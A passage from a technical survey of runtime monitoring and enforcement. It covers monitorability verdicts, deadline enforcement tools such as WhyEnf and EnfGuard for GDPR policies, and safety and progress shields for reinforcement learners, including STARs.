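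The table's entry for guarantee properties depends on whether the definition of enforcement allows an empty output that violates the property. Ligatti and colleagues held that no edit automaton can enforce "the run must contain an audit", because the empty run contains none. Falcone and colleagues let the enforcer output nothing when no prefix is acceptable, and suggested that an implementation could tag this output as incorrect when it violates the property. Their definition makes the audit rule enforceable, but the enforcer's output can then violate the rule.

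To connect observers with enforcers, they use four verdicts instead of three, splitting "unknown" into "currently true" and "currently false" according to whether the run would be acceptable if it stopped now. These two verdicts can change as the run goes on. An enforcement monitor is then the observer's automaton with each verdict replaced by an operation. For P, the monitor works as follows.

| Situation | Three-valued verdict | Four-valued verdict | Enforcer's operation |
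|---|---|---|---|
| no request outstanding, no x so far | unknown | currently true | release the buffer and the new action |
| a request outstanding, no x so far | unknown | currently false | store the new action |
| x has occurred | false | false | halt |

A fourth operation, switching the enforcer off, corresponds to the verdict "true", which never arises for P.

The table shows how an enforcer can handle a property that no observer can decide. The observer has to judge the whole infinite run that the system attempts, which depends on actions that haven't happened yet. The enforcer only has to decide whether releasing the buffer now would leave the output acceptable, and it can do that from a finite prefix. On r w w w …, the enforcer can therefore keep the request in the buffer without ever learning whether an s is coming.

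The four verdicts are useful to an observer too. Falcone and colleagues consider the rule "p always holds, or q eventually does". Suppose two runs have each taken two steps, and q has not held in either. In the first run p held at both steps, and in the second it held only at the first step. Three-valued monitoring returns "unknown" for both runs, while four-valued monitoring returns "currently true" for the first and "currently false" for the second. For guaranteed service, an operator who sees "currently false" knows that someone is waiting, but not whether the wait will end.

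### An error in an alternative definition

Falcone and colleagues used this idea to propose a new definition of monitorability. A property is monitorable with a given set of verdicts if no acceptable finite run receives the same verdict as an unacceptable one. With four verdicts, every property in the hierarchy is monitorable. They claimed that with only "true", "false" and "unknown", the monitorable properties are exactly the safety properties and the guarantee properties.

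Aceto and colleagues found that this last claim is wrong. If a property accepts no finite runs, no acceptable finite run can share a verdict with an unacceptable one, so the property meets the definition automatically. "s occurs infinitely often" is such a property if only infinite runs can satisfy it, and it is neither a safety nor a guarantee property.

Falcone and colleagues might object that in their framework, a finite run satisfies "s occurs infinitely often" if it ends in s. Aceto and colleagues therefore give another counterexample that follows this convention. The property requires both failures and successes to occur infinitely often. A finite run would have to end in both a failure and a success, which is impossible, so again no finite run satisfies the property. The infinite run that alternates between the two does satisfy it, so the property is not empty. The published proof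 had assumed that a property accepting no finite runs must be a safety or guarantee property.

The error does not affect the result on enforcement by buffering. But as Aceto and colleagues point out, being "monitorable" in the four-valued sense means much less than the word suggests. The property "eventually s occurs at every step" counts as monitorable, even though no sound monitor can ever reach a final verdict on it.

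### Robust temporal logic

Another response to the 43 unmonitorable formulas is to change what the monitor reports. Paulo Tabuada and Daniel Neider had designed robust LTL to distinguish small violations from large ones. In ordinary LTL, "p always holds" is simply false whether p fails once or at every step. Robust LTL replaces the single truth value with four bits, which for this formula answer four questions:

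1. Does p hold at every step? (G p)
2. Does p hold at every step from some point on? (F G p)
3. Does p hold at infinitely many steps? (G F p)
4. Does p hold at least once? (F p)

A "yes" to any question implies a "yes" to all the later ones, so there are five possible values, from 1111 (no violation) through 0111, 0011 and 0001 to 0000 (p never holds).

Mascle, Neider and colleagues apply the three-valued idea to each bit separately in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*. Their example is a drone that should always fly stably. Before take-off the verdict is ????, since nothing is known. If wind makes the start shaky, the verdict becomes 0???, because the drone has not been stable at every step. Once the drone steadies, the verdict becomes 0??1, which records that it has been stable at least once. An ordinary monitor would have returned "false" at the first wobble and nothing afterwards. The two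 middle bits stay unknown on every prefix, because they depend on the infinite future.

They then repeated the experiment on the same 97 formulas. Of these, 43 were unmonitorable in ordinary LTL, but none were in robust LTL. For 76 of the 97, the robust monitor also had more distinct outputs than the ordinary one. On the 54 formulas that were monitorable in both logics, robust monitors had only about 1.5 times as many states on average, and none of the robust monitors had more than eight states.

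The improvement from 44% unmonitorable to none is smaller than it looks. A robust formula counts as monitorable if, after every prefix, at least one of the four bits has been decided or still could be, and that bit may be much easier to decide than the original property. For "s occurs infinitely often", the first three bits are each true only if s occurs infinitely often, and they stay unknown forever. The fourth is true if s occurs at least once.

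For guaranteed service, the decidable bit is even less informative. It is 1 if "if a request arrives now, an s eventually follows" holds at one or more steps. Any step without a request satisfies this condition, so on the run r w w w … the verdict becomes ???1 at the first w and never changes. The formula is monitorable in robust LTL, but its monitor cannot distinguish a server that answers every request from one that answers none.

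Robust LTL also has unmonitorable formulas, such as the negation of "s occurs infinitely often". The logic defines negation using only the first bit of the formula being negated, so all four bits of the result depend on whether s occurs infinitely often. An observer can't decide that from a finite prefix, so the verdict is always ????.

### Scores instead of verdicts

Robust LTL has five truth values, but many requirements are a matter of degree, such as keeping customers' waits short. In *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023), Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç extended safety and liveness to properties that assign each infinite run a score, where higher is better.

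A quantitative property is safe if, whenever the claim "this run will score at least v" is false, the run has a finite prefix that no continuation can bring to a score of v or more. Let a run's score be minus the length of its longest wait for service. The eleventh step of any wait refutes the claim that no wait in the run exceeds ten steps. On r w w w … the monitor can rule out a longest wait of ten steps, then of a hundred, then of a thousand. It can never establish that the wait is infinite, but its upper bound on the score keeps falling, and an operator learns more from that bound than from the verdict "unknown".

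The split into safety and liveness carries over. Let Φ(σ) be the score of the run σ, and let C(σ) be the limit, as the prefix of σ grows, of the best score that some continuation could still achieve. C is the safety part, and C(σ) is never lower than Φ(σ). The liveness part L(σ) equals Φ(σ) where Φ(σ) is lower than C(σ), and the maximum score everywhere else. Then

Φ(σ) = min(C(σ), L(σ)).

If the only scores are 0 and 1, this is the 1985 theorem, with C as the closure.

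Some scores have no useful safety part. Suppose a server's score is the long-run fraction of time when nobody is waiting. Even after a year of outages, uninterrupted service from then on would bring the score to 1, so C(σ) is 1 for every run. A monitor can report the fraction so far, but that number doesn't limit the final score.

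## Since 2010: deadlines, clocks and actions outside the enforcer's control

Nobody can tell from a prefix of an execution whether a wait for service will ever end, but designers can limit how long the wait may last. If they require service "within k steps" instead of "eventually", the requirement becomes a safety property, often called bounded liveness. But an enforcer that detects an approaching deadline may have no way to meet it. Much of the research since 2010 has concerned what an enforcer can prevent and what it can bring about.

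### What a deadline changes

With a limit of three steps, the rule for the example system becomes

G(r → F≤3 s),

where F≤3 s means that s occurs within the next three steps. The prefix r w w w violates the rule, and no continuation can repair it because the three steps have passed. Every violation looks like this, with an r and then three actions that do not include an s, so the rule is a safety property.

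The rule also rejects some runs that satisfy guaranteed service. In r w w w s w w w …, for example, the system serves the only request one step too late. A limit of four steps would allow this run, but no fixed limit allows every run with guaranteed service. Consider

r s r w s r w w s r w w w s …

The system answers every request, but each wait is one step longer than the last, so the waits eventually exceed any limit. Few operators would mind if a limit ruled out such a run. In practice, the limit is hard to choose, because a short one penalises ordinary slow answers and a long one keeps customers waiting before the enforcer intervenes.

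A monitor that can only halt the system can enforce the three-step limit, provided a run that stops before the limit counts as acceptable. If the system attempts a third w after r, the monitor halts it, so only r w w takes effect. The request never waits three steps, but the customer never gets an answer.

Schneider considered a policy of real-time availability, under which nobody may be denied a service for more than a set number of seconds. This policy is a safety property, as Schneider's theorem requires for enforcement, but a monitor cannot enforce a limit in seconds by halting the system, because the clock keeps running.

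### Actions that an enforcer can only observe

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, published by Basin, Jugé and colleagues in 2012, accounted for such cases by dividing actions into controllable and only-observable ones. An enforcer can prevent a controllable action by terminating the system before the action takes effect. It learns of an only-observable action but cannot prevent it. A clock tick is only observable. An administrator's decision to give a user a new role is also only observable for most parts of a computer system, although each part can still decide what to let that user do.

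Their two test policies both have a limit of three time units:

- *Lockout.* After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- *Delivery.* The system must deliver within three time units of every request, unless it stops first.

The enforcer receives a tick whenever a time unit passes. Ticks and failures are only observable, while logins, requests and deliveries are controllable.

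The lockout policy is enforceable. After a failure, the enforcer counts ticks and refuses every login until enough have passed. It doesn't need to control the failure or the clock.

The delivery policy is not enforceable. After "request, tick, tick, tick" the system can still deliver in time, so the enforcer has no reason to intervene. If a fourth tick comes next, the system misses the deadline, and the enforcer cannot refuse a tick. It also can't halt the system before that tick, because in this model it halts a system only by refusing a controllable action, and an idle system attempts none. Refusing the original request would prevent the violation, but it would also block systems that deliver on time.

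Basin and colleagues turned this reasoning into an exact condition. Let O be the set of only-observable actions and U the set of runs that can occur at all, which in this example are the runs in which time never stops. They assume that an algorithm can recognise the finite runs in U. A policy Q is then enforceable exactly when

1. every run in U that violates Q has a prefix that does not end in an action from O and that has no continuation in both Q and U,
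2. an algorithm can decide, for every finite run, whether it is a prefix of some run in both Q and U, and
3. the empty run is in Q.

If O is empty and U contains every run, the first condition is the ordinary definition of safety. Otherwise, it also requires the enforcer to have an action it can refuse.

The run "fail, tick, login" violates the lockout policy, and no continuation can repair it. It ends in a login, which the enforcer can refuse. The run "request, tick, tick, tick, tick" violates the delivery policy. The system could still deliver in time after any shorter prefix, so the run could no longer be repaired only after the last tick. The enforcer cannot refuse a tick, so the policy fails the first condition.

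Whether a property counts as safety or liveness can also depend on which runs U contains. "Ticks occur infinitely often" is normally a liveness property. If U contains only infinite runs in which time never stops, every run in U satisfies the property, so it becomes a safety property. The enforcer then has nothing to do, because an assumption about the environment already guarantees the ticks.

An algorithm can check the first condition when a finite automaton describes the policy. If the automaton is deterministic, the algorithm looks for a point where the run is still acceptable but an action that the enforcer can only observe, not prevent, would make it unacceptable. The automaton for the delivery policy reaches such a point after three ticks without a delivery. Checking the condition is PSPACE-complete for finite automata in general. For temporal formulas with numerical time limits, it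 is EXPSPACE-complete, which is provably harder.

No algorithm can solve the problem for all pushdown automata, which also have an unlimited stack for storing symbols. One policy that needs a stack requires a system, after a failure, to undo its earlier actions in reverse order before it continues. An enforcer can enforce this policy if it controls every action, but not if it can observe failures without controlling them, because a second failure might interrupt the undoing.

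### Monitors that must respond

The enforcer in Basin and colleagues' model cannot deliver anything itself. An edit automaton could insert a delivery, but Ligatti points out in his slides that the theory of edit automata assumes the system keeps attempting actions whatever happens to earlier ones.

Ligatti and Reddy (2010), in *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results*, introduced the mandatory results automaton, which makes the opposite assumption. The program waits for a result after every action. The automaton sits between the program and the system that executes its actions, usually an operating system. Its transition function is

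δ : Q × E → Q × E,

where Q is the set of states and E contains both actions and results. Whenever the automaton reads an action from the program or a result from the operating system, it responds either by sending an action to the operating system or by returning a result to the program.

For example, suppose a program tries to shut down the computer. The automaton sends the operating system a different action, which opens a confirmation window. If the user clicks "OK", the automaton sends the shutdown command. If the user clicks "cancel", it returns an empty result to the program, which can then continue.

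Such an automaton is more powerful than a halting monitor because it can change both actions and results. For example, it can remove hidden files from a directory listing before the program receives it. But it is less powerful than an edit automaton because it cannot store a request and wait to see what the program does next. The program does nothing until it receives a result. Ligatti and Reddy consider the edit automaton's ability to postpone decisions indefinitely to be normally unrealistic, for much the same reason that an enforcer cannot hold back an email until the reply arrives.

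Policies in this model can cover what the monitor reads as well as what it sends. The policy for hidden files has the following parts:

- When the program asks for a listing, the monitor must forward the request.
- The run is then acceptable even if the operating system never returns a listing.
- If a listing does arrive, the monitor must return the filtered version to the program.

This policy is not a safety property, because a run that stops just after the program asks for a listing violates it, but the run becomes acceptable if it continues and the monitor forwards the request. The monitor can still enforce the policy, because the policy makes the monitor responsible only for steps it can take itself. In *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model*, Reddy (2009) found that result-returning monitors can enforce all safety policies and some nontrivial liveness policies.

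Ligatti's slides also give an exact condition for sound enforcement. There must be a set R of finite runs, whose members an algorithm can list, with these properties:

1. R contains the empty run.
2. If a run in R continues with a new input, then either the policy allows the run to stop there, or the monitor has a response that satisfies the policy and keeps the run in R.
3. Every infinite run that violates the policy has a prefix outside R, after which a further input arrives.

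R plays a similar role to a shield's winning region. As long as the run stays in R, the monitor has an acceptable move whatever the program or operating system does next.

However, a mandatory results automaton acts only when it receives an input. If a program sends nothing more after a request, the automaton cannot act and the deadline passes.

### Acting before the clock ticks

An enforcer that can initiate actions itself avoids this problem. Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2020), in *Runtime Enforcement for Control System Security*, designed one for industrial controllers that attackers may have corrupted. Their monitors correct or suppress wrong commands, and also issue commands when the controller fails to issue the right ones. Issuing commands is necessary when the danger is a missing command, as with the Airbus fuel pumps.

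For software that handles personal data, *Real-Time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2022) studied enforcers that can cause and suppress actions in real time, but only in reaction to what the system does. Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, removed that restriction in 2024. Their tool, WhyEnf, divides actions into those it can cause, those it can suppress and those it can only observe. It can intervene at three kinds of moment:

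- before a suppressable action, when it can block the action or cause others;
- after any other action, when it can cause further actions in response;
- just before each clock tick, when it can cause actions even if the system has attempted nothing.

Users write policies in metric first-order temporal logic, which extends G and F with time limits and with variables for data. One example comes from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. If a user u asks for a piece of data d in category c to be deleted, the system must delete it within 30 days:

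G ∀c, d, u (deletion_request(c, d, u) → F≤30 delete(c, d, u)).

Suppose a user asks for a deletion on day 10 and the system does nothing until day 50. WhyEnf handles the request as follows.

| Day | Activity in the system | Days left | WhyEnf's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | the user asks for the deletion | 30 | records the obligation |
| 11 | none | 29 | none |
| 39 | none | 1 | none |
| 40 | none | 0 | deletes the data before the clock moves to day 41 |
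| 50 | the system uses some other data | no obligation left | none |

If the system deletes the data itself before the deadline, WhyEnf does not intervene.

The deletion policy has the same form as the delivery policy that Basin and colleagues' enforcer could not enforce, but WhyEnf can enforce it by performing the missing action. A company that controls its own database can delete a record with a single command, but it cannot guarantee a van's arrival that way. As *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) explains, the actions an enforcer can cause or suppress depend on what the system does and how it connects to the enforcer.

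The enforcer also has to be fast enough. Hublet and colleagues require the time t between two clock ticks to satisfy

t > δ(system) + 2δ(communication) + δ(enforcer).

The terms on the right are the worst-case times for the system to report its actions and carry out the enforcer's commands, for a message to travel in each direction, and for the enforcer to decide. The condition is easy to meet when deadlines are measured in days and much harder when they are measured in milliseconds.

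### "Eventually" without a date

Another GDPR policy in the same work requires the system to eventually delete all the data it collects, without giving a deadline. WhyEnf can enforce this only by deleting the data within a chosen number of days b. The choice of b is arbitrary, and the enforcer may delete data that the system would have deleted a little later.

Hublet and colleagues prove that an enforcer in their model can be both sound and transparent only for a safety property. The reasoning is like the dilemma for halting monitors. Edit automata can avoid that dilemma for some liveness properties by holding actions back, but WhyEnf has to respond to each action as it happens and can't change the past.

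The data minimisation policy in the case study is unenforceable even with a deadline. It requires the system to eventually use any data it collects, so that it does not collect data needlessly. The enforcer can only observe collection, and it can suppress uses of data but not cause them, so it can neither prevent unnecessary collection nor make the system use the data afterwards.

### How fast proactive enforcers run

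Hublet and colleagues tested WhyEnf on the log of a real system, with 5,630 events over 515 days. They had no access to the system, so they replayed the log at increasing speeds. At 400,000 times the original speed, they replayed each day of the log in about a fifth of a second, and the tool kept up on all six enforceable policies. Events arrived at an average of 51 per second, and the tool's slowest response took 96 milliseconds. On the two policies that concern only future deletions, it could process about 600 events per second and never took longer than 19 milliseconds to respond.

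Enforcing a deadline can take less time than monitoring it. On the 30-day deletion policy, a monitor built from the same software took up to 434 milliseconds to respond, while WhyEnf took at most 19 milliseconds, even with the log replayed 32 times faster. An enforcer that can delete the data itself doesn't need to keep the history of past events for this policy. For policies about past events, such as whether a user had given consent, WhyEnf's delays were up to about twice the monitor's.

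Its successor, EnfGuard, supports policies that involve calculations, such as counting events or detecting unusual values. One policy in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) requires an alert when a data centre's servers have rebooted unexpectedly often within 30 minutes compared with servers in other centres. EnfGuard could enforce all 39 policies tested, while WhyEnf supported only 17. The table shows the highest rate at which EnfGuard kept up for each group of policies.

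| Policies | Number | Events per second | Slowest response (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 6 | 810 to 3,238 | 2 to 3 |
| GDPR, with custom functions | 6 | 1,619 to 3,238 | 2 to 4 |
| Data use in a Nokia research project | 11 | 3,053 to 14,013 | 5 to 29 |
| Operation of a large distributed platform | 8 | 59 to 3,744, but one policy too slow | 3 to 281 |
| Fraud detection | 6 | 20 to 640 | 9 to 392 |
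| Detection of outliers | 2 | 160 | 31 to 32 |

The fraud and outlier tests used synthetic logs, and the others used logs from real systems. The ranges are wide because the amount of computation depends heavily on the policy. Simple rules about data use need little, while repeated calculations over many events need a lot. On the largest GDPR policy, EnfGuard processed 810 events per second, compared with 25 for WhyEnf, but it was slower than WhyEnf on some small policies.

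An enforcer that causes actions can trigger its own rules. For example, a policy might require that whenever A(x) occurs, A(x + 1) occurs at the same moment. Once the system performs A(1), the enforcer must cause A(2), which requires it to cause A(3), and so on without end. EnfGuard checks each policy in advance and rejects any that might lead to such a chain. The check rejects some policies unnecessarily, because no algorithm can identify exactly which policies in this logic are enforceable.

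Deadlines that vary from case to case also need extra work, because the time limits in the logic are fixed numbers. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) addresses this for requests from a simulated vehicle, where the time allowed for a decision depends on data in the request. The exact deadline is calculated when the vehicle sends the request and included in the message, so the monitor only has to compare two times.

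All these tools act on reports from the system, so their guarantees depend on accurate reports and on the system carrying out their commands. Hublet, Basin and colleagues, in *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (2025), note that policies usually describe abstract events, while software performs low-level actions, and developers have to connect the two. In the deletion policy, "delete" is one event, but a company may keep copies of the data in several databases and backups. If the developers connect the event to deletion in only one of them, the enforcer will record the deadline as met even though the other copies remain.

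## Since 2015: shields on reinforcement learners

WhyEnf can wait until the last moment to meet a deletion deadline because a single command is enough to delete the data. Getting a robot to its charger takes more than one command, so a shield has to intervene while the robot still has enough battery to get there. Shields therefore need a model of the environment to determine when to intervene.

Most research on shields concerns reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner repeatedly observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. By trial and error, it learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns as much reward as possible over time.

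### From circuits to learners

Shields began in hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposes them to protect circuits too complex to verify in full. The shield reads a circuit's inputs and outputs and corrects any output that would break one of a few critical rules. Earlier kinds of enforcer, which halt a system, hold back its outputs or insert extra steps, would not work here because a circuit has to output something at every tick of its clock.

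Their example is a set of traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The two roads must never both have a green light. Both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and also whenever the green light passes from one road to the other. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller then outputs green for both. The shield can correct this to "farm road green" or "both red". Either is safe, but the rules for the next step depend on which one the controller should have output. The shield can't determine this yet, so it tracks both possibilities. If the controller next gives the highway green, the shield treats "both red" as the intended output, since otherwise the controller would have made a second mistake.

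Bloem and colleagues also required that the shield depart from the controller's outputs for at most k consecutive steps after a violation becomes unavoidable. If a second violation occurs during those steps, the shield keeps enforcing the rules but no longer tries to keep its changes small.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted the idea to learners, which discover that an action is dangerous by trying it. They compute the shield before training, from the safety part of the specification and a rough model of the environment, and leave everything else to the reward. A shield for a car might enforce red lights and speed limits, while the car learns from the reward to arrive quickly and drive smoothly.

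### Computing the winning region

The designers treat the problem as a game between the system and its environment, which the system wins if the game never enters a bad state. The real environment may not act as an opponent, but a strategy that beats the worst possible opponent is safe however the environment behaves.

Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, describe how to compute the winning region:

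1. Start with the set W of all states that are not bad.
2. If it is the system's turn in some state and every action leads out of W, remove that state.
3. If it is the environment's turn in some state and at least one move leads out of W, remove that state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to remove.

The states that remain form the winning region W. In each, the system has at least one action that keeps the game inside W, and the shield allows exactly the actions that do so.

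Alshiekh and colleagues work through the example of a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, between 0 and 1 litres flow out and, when the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

The removal works backwards from an overflow at 100 litres:

- Suppose the valve has to stay open for one more second. At 98 litres or more, the tank could overflow in that second, so the algorithm removes these states.
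- Suppose the valve has to stay open for two more seconds. At 96 litres, the level could reach 98 with one second left, which is a removed state. The algorithm therefore removes every such state from 96 litres upwards.
- Suppose the valve is closed and free to open. Opening it at 94 litres could lead to 96 litres with two seconds left. The algorithm keeps this state, because the valve can stay closed, but the shield forbids opening it.

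The shield therefore never opens the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, and 3 litres could drain away in that time. The game has 602 states, and a computer can build the shield in less than a second.

Engineers can place a shield before or after the learner. A shield placed before the learner gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield placed after the learner replaces unsafe choices with safe ones, and it also works on a policy that is already trained. If the learner is still training, the engineers have to decide how to score a replaced action. They can penalize the unsafe choice or give it the reward that the replacement received. In both cases the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

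Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation and forbids an action only when the modeled environment could then force a violation. Both results assume that the model covers everything the real environment can do.

In the simulations, shielding did not reduce the learner's reward. An unshielded learner driving a car around a block was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In *Seaquest*, an Atari game about a submarine that must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shielded learner scored about as well as the unshielded one without breaking the oxygen rule. On the water tank, both learners found an optimal policy, but the shielded one did so sooner.

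None of these shields makes the learner complete its task. One of the simulated robots earned its reward by visiting coloured regions in a fixed order, and the shield only stopped it from crashing. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the shield limits the risk of sliding into lava, and only the reward leads the agent towards the goal.

### Why progress has no most permissive shield

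The water tank's shield is as permissive as a safe shield can be. It allows every action that keeps the tank in the winning region. Any strategy that is sure to avoid an overflow must stay in that region, so the shield never blocks an action such a strategy would take. Bernet and colleagues prove that every safety game has a most permissive winning strategy of this kind, and that it needs no memory of earlier moves.

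They also prove that, conversely, any game with a most permissive winning strategy is in effect a safety game, because every infinite run that stays inside the winning region wins.

A small example shows why progress is different. An agent has two choices, "wait" and "go". Going takes it to its goal, and waiting leaves it where it is. The specification requires it to reach the goal eventually. All of these plans succeed:

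go
wait, go
wait, wait, go
…

Suppose a shield allows all of these plans. After any number n of waits, it must allow another, because the plan with n + 1 waits needs it. The shield therefore never forbids waiting, and an agent that waits forever passes every check without reaching the goal. Any limit on waiting would stop that agent but also rule out some successful plans, as in the earlier example of the agent that must play a at least once. None of these limits gives a most permissive shield, because a higher limit always allows more plans.

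The general proof follows the same steps. Suppose the winning region contains an infinite run that loses. The system can follow any prefix of that run and then switch to a strategy that wins. A strategy that allowed all these plans would allow every prefix of the losing run, and therefore the run itself, because a strategy can forbid a run only by forbidding one of its steps. In terms of the 1985 definitions, the runs that a shield allows always form a closed set, but the successful plans converge to waiting forever. Machine closure doesn't rule out losing runs either, because it ensures only that success stays possible.

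Some progress goals have a most permissive shield. For example, if a conveyor belt carries the agent to its goal whatever the agent does while on it, then every run that stays in the winning region reaches the goal, so the shield only has to keep the agent on the belt.

For the other cases, researchers have used weaker requirements. Bernet and colleagues call a strategy permissive if it allows every run of every memoryless winning strategy. A memoryless strategy bases its choices only on the current state, so in the example the only one that wins is to go immediately. Bernet and colleagues show how to compute a permissive strategy for any parity game, a type of game that can express all the progress goals discussed here. Their method counts visits to undesirable states and treats exceeding a limit as reaching a bad state, which turns the problem into a safety game. *Down the Borel Hierarchy*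 (2012) discusses extending the approach to Muller games, in which the winner depends on which states recur forever. Designers would choose a memory size and require the strategy to allow every run of every winning strategy up to that size.

*Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) instead scores each strategy based on the average weight of the moves it blocks, so two strategies can be compared even when each allows runs that the other forbids.

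### Four ways to add progress

A shield can guarantee progress if its designers add an assumption or accept a stricter rule. The simplest option is to limit how many times the agent can wait, which turns its task into a safety property (bounded liveness) with a most permissive shield. But "go" has to work when the shield forces it, and it may not, for example if a door is locked.

In the second approach, the designers compute a strategy that reaches the goal whatever the environment does, and the shield switches to it when the learner has delayed too long. This works only if such a strategy exists and the designers have a model accurate enough to find it.

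Engineers can also train the backup strategy, but then they lose the proof. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) trains a backup policy to reach a target while avoiding unsafe states, and estimates how likely it is to succeed from each state. When that estimate drops too low, the backup takes over from the normal policy. The table shows the average number of successes in 100 trials on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

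| Noise level | With the backup | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99.1 | 97.1 |
| 0.15 | 97.2 | 90.8 |
| 0.20 | 91.0 | 83.1 |

The backup helped at every noise level, but at the highest one the robot still failed in about 9 trials out of 100.

Third, the designers can assume that the environment cooperates. If somebody else controls the door and keeps it shut, no strategy can get the agent through. But the designers may assume that the door opens again and again. No monitor can confirm or refute this assumption, just as none can confirm or refute guaranteed service. The assumption makes the goal reachable, but it doesn't make the agent walk through the door.

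The last option is to rely on randomness. If the learner chooses "go" with probability 0.01 at each visit to the waiting state, the chance that it has made no progress after n visits is 0.99ⁿ.

| Visits | Chance of no progress |
|---|---|
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

The chance that the agent has not yet reached its goal tends to zero over time, so the agent reaches the goal with probability 1. But that chance is never exactly zero, so the agent is not certain to meet any deadline.

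The argument also requires that the probability of "go" not shrink too quickly. Many learners explore less as training continues. If the probability is 1/4 at the first visit, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance that the agent never goes is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) … = 1/2.

A deterministic learner, which always picks the action it currently rates highest, may never go at all.

*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) deals with agents that have incomplete information about their surroundings. Its specifications require the agent to reach a target and avoid unsafe states, both with probability 1. The shield keeps the agent out of dead ends, from which it could no longer reach the target with probability 1. A learner that keeps trying all the allowed actions at random will eventually reach the target, but one that settles into a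 safe loop will not.

### STARs: raising the odds of progress

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, combine randomness with a step limit. Their shields, called STARs, work on finished policies that choose actions at random. They build on strategy templates, from *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023). A template describes infinitely many winning strategies at once, using three kinds of condition:

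- The agent must never take certain moves.
- It must eventually stop taking certain other moves.
- If it keeps returning forever to states that offer a certain group of moves, it must keep taking moves from that group. This is called a live group.

In the waiting example, "go" forms a live group. The template accepts every plan with a finite number of waits and rejects only the run that waits forever. It avoids the problem of the most permissive shield because it is not a step-by-step rule. This also means a shield cannot enforce it by checking each step, since no finite number of waits violates it.

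STARs therefore change the probabilities. For each live group, the shield counts the agent's visits since it last took one of the group's moves. If the learner would choose "go" with probability p and has waited k times in a row, the shield gives "go" the weight

p + γk,

and then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. The number γ is the enforcement parameter, which operators can adjust while the agent runs. Unsafe moves get a weight of zero, and moves that the agent must eventually abandon lose weight each time it takes them.

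For p = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, the last two columns give the chance that the agent waits at least this many times in a row.

| Waits so far | Probability of "go" next | Chance of waiting this long with STARs | Chance without STARs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| 5 | 34% | 40% | 95% |
| 10 | 50.5% | 2.7% | 90% |
| 20 | 67% | 0.0003% | 82% |

STARs also have a second parameter, a threshold below which they remove an action. With a threshold of 0.005, they remove "wait" after 1,970 waits in a row, and the agent has to go. So when STARs make progress certain, they do it with a step limit, which the agent in this example will almost never reach.

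Anand and colleagues prove that every run that starts in the winning region satisfies the specification, with certainty if the template models the environment as an opponent and with probability 1 if it models the environment as random. The result covers every specification that LTL can express and some that it cannot. The shield needs a correct graph of which states can follow each action, but not the probabilities, the rewards or the inner workings of the policy. The policy must give every action a nonzero probability, so engineers first have to add a little randomness to a deterministic policy.

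They also prove that interference can be small. For any fixed number of steps, designers can choose parameters so that each sequence of events that could still lead to success remains almost as likely as before. Reducing interference this way requires a smaller γ, which lets the agent put off its duties for longer.

The main test, FactoryBot, puts a robot in a grid with walls. The robot has learned to collect rewards in one area, and the shield must make it keep returning to another. Anand and colleagues ran the test on 383 random grids, from 5 × 5 to 13 × 13 squares, for 100,000 steps each. For comparison, they added untargeted random moves to the same policy. On a grid where the robot can get from any square to any other, random moves are enough to bring it back to the required area infinitely often with probability 1, although the visits are rare. At a similar average reward, the robot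 with STARs visited the required area much more often. Raising γ increased the visits further and reduced the reward, especially on grids where the two areas were far apart.

Random wandering is an easy baseline to beat. The closest existing shields were not available for testing, so the experiment does not show whether STARs outperform them.

In a second test, a simulated lunar lander had learned to touch down safely, though not always on the landing pad. A safety shield could prevent crashes but could not make it land on the pad. STARs steered it there, using a grid as a rough model of the lander's continuous motion. The evidence is recordings of landings rather than success rates.

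### Repairing a shield's assumptions

STARs rely on a correct transition graph. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, studied what to do when the environment breaks the rules the designers assumed. They write specifications in GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic. Leaving out conditions on the starting state, these have the form

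(G A ∧ GF E₁ ∧ GF E₂ ∧ …) → (G B ∧ GF S₁ ∧ GF S₂ ∧ …).

If the environment always obeys A and makes each Eᵢ true infinitely often, then the system must always obey B and make each Sᵢ true infinitely often. An algorithm can compute a winning strategy for such a specification in polynomial time. For LTL in general, the time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

The shield keeps the agent inside the winning region of this game. Georgescu and colleagues prove that as long as the environment obeys the assumptions, the agent can still achieve the progress goals from every state it visits. The shield is "liveness-preserving" in this sense, but they add that it does not enforce the goals. In the waiting example, it would keep the agent away from places where "go" no longer works, but would let it wait forever.

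A checker watches for broken assumptions. When it finds one, the system pauses the agent and repairs the specification:

1. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumption until it fits what happened.
2. A second program checks whether the system can still meet its guarantees.
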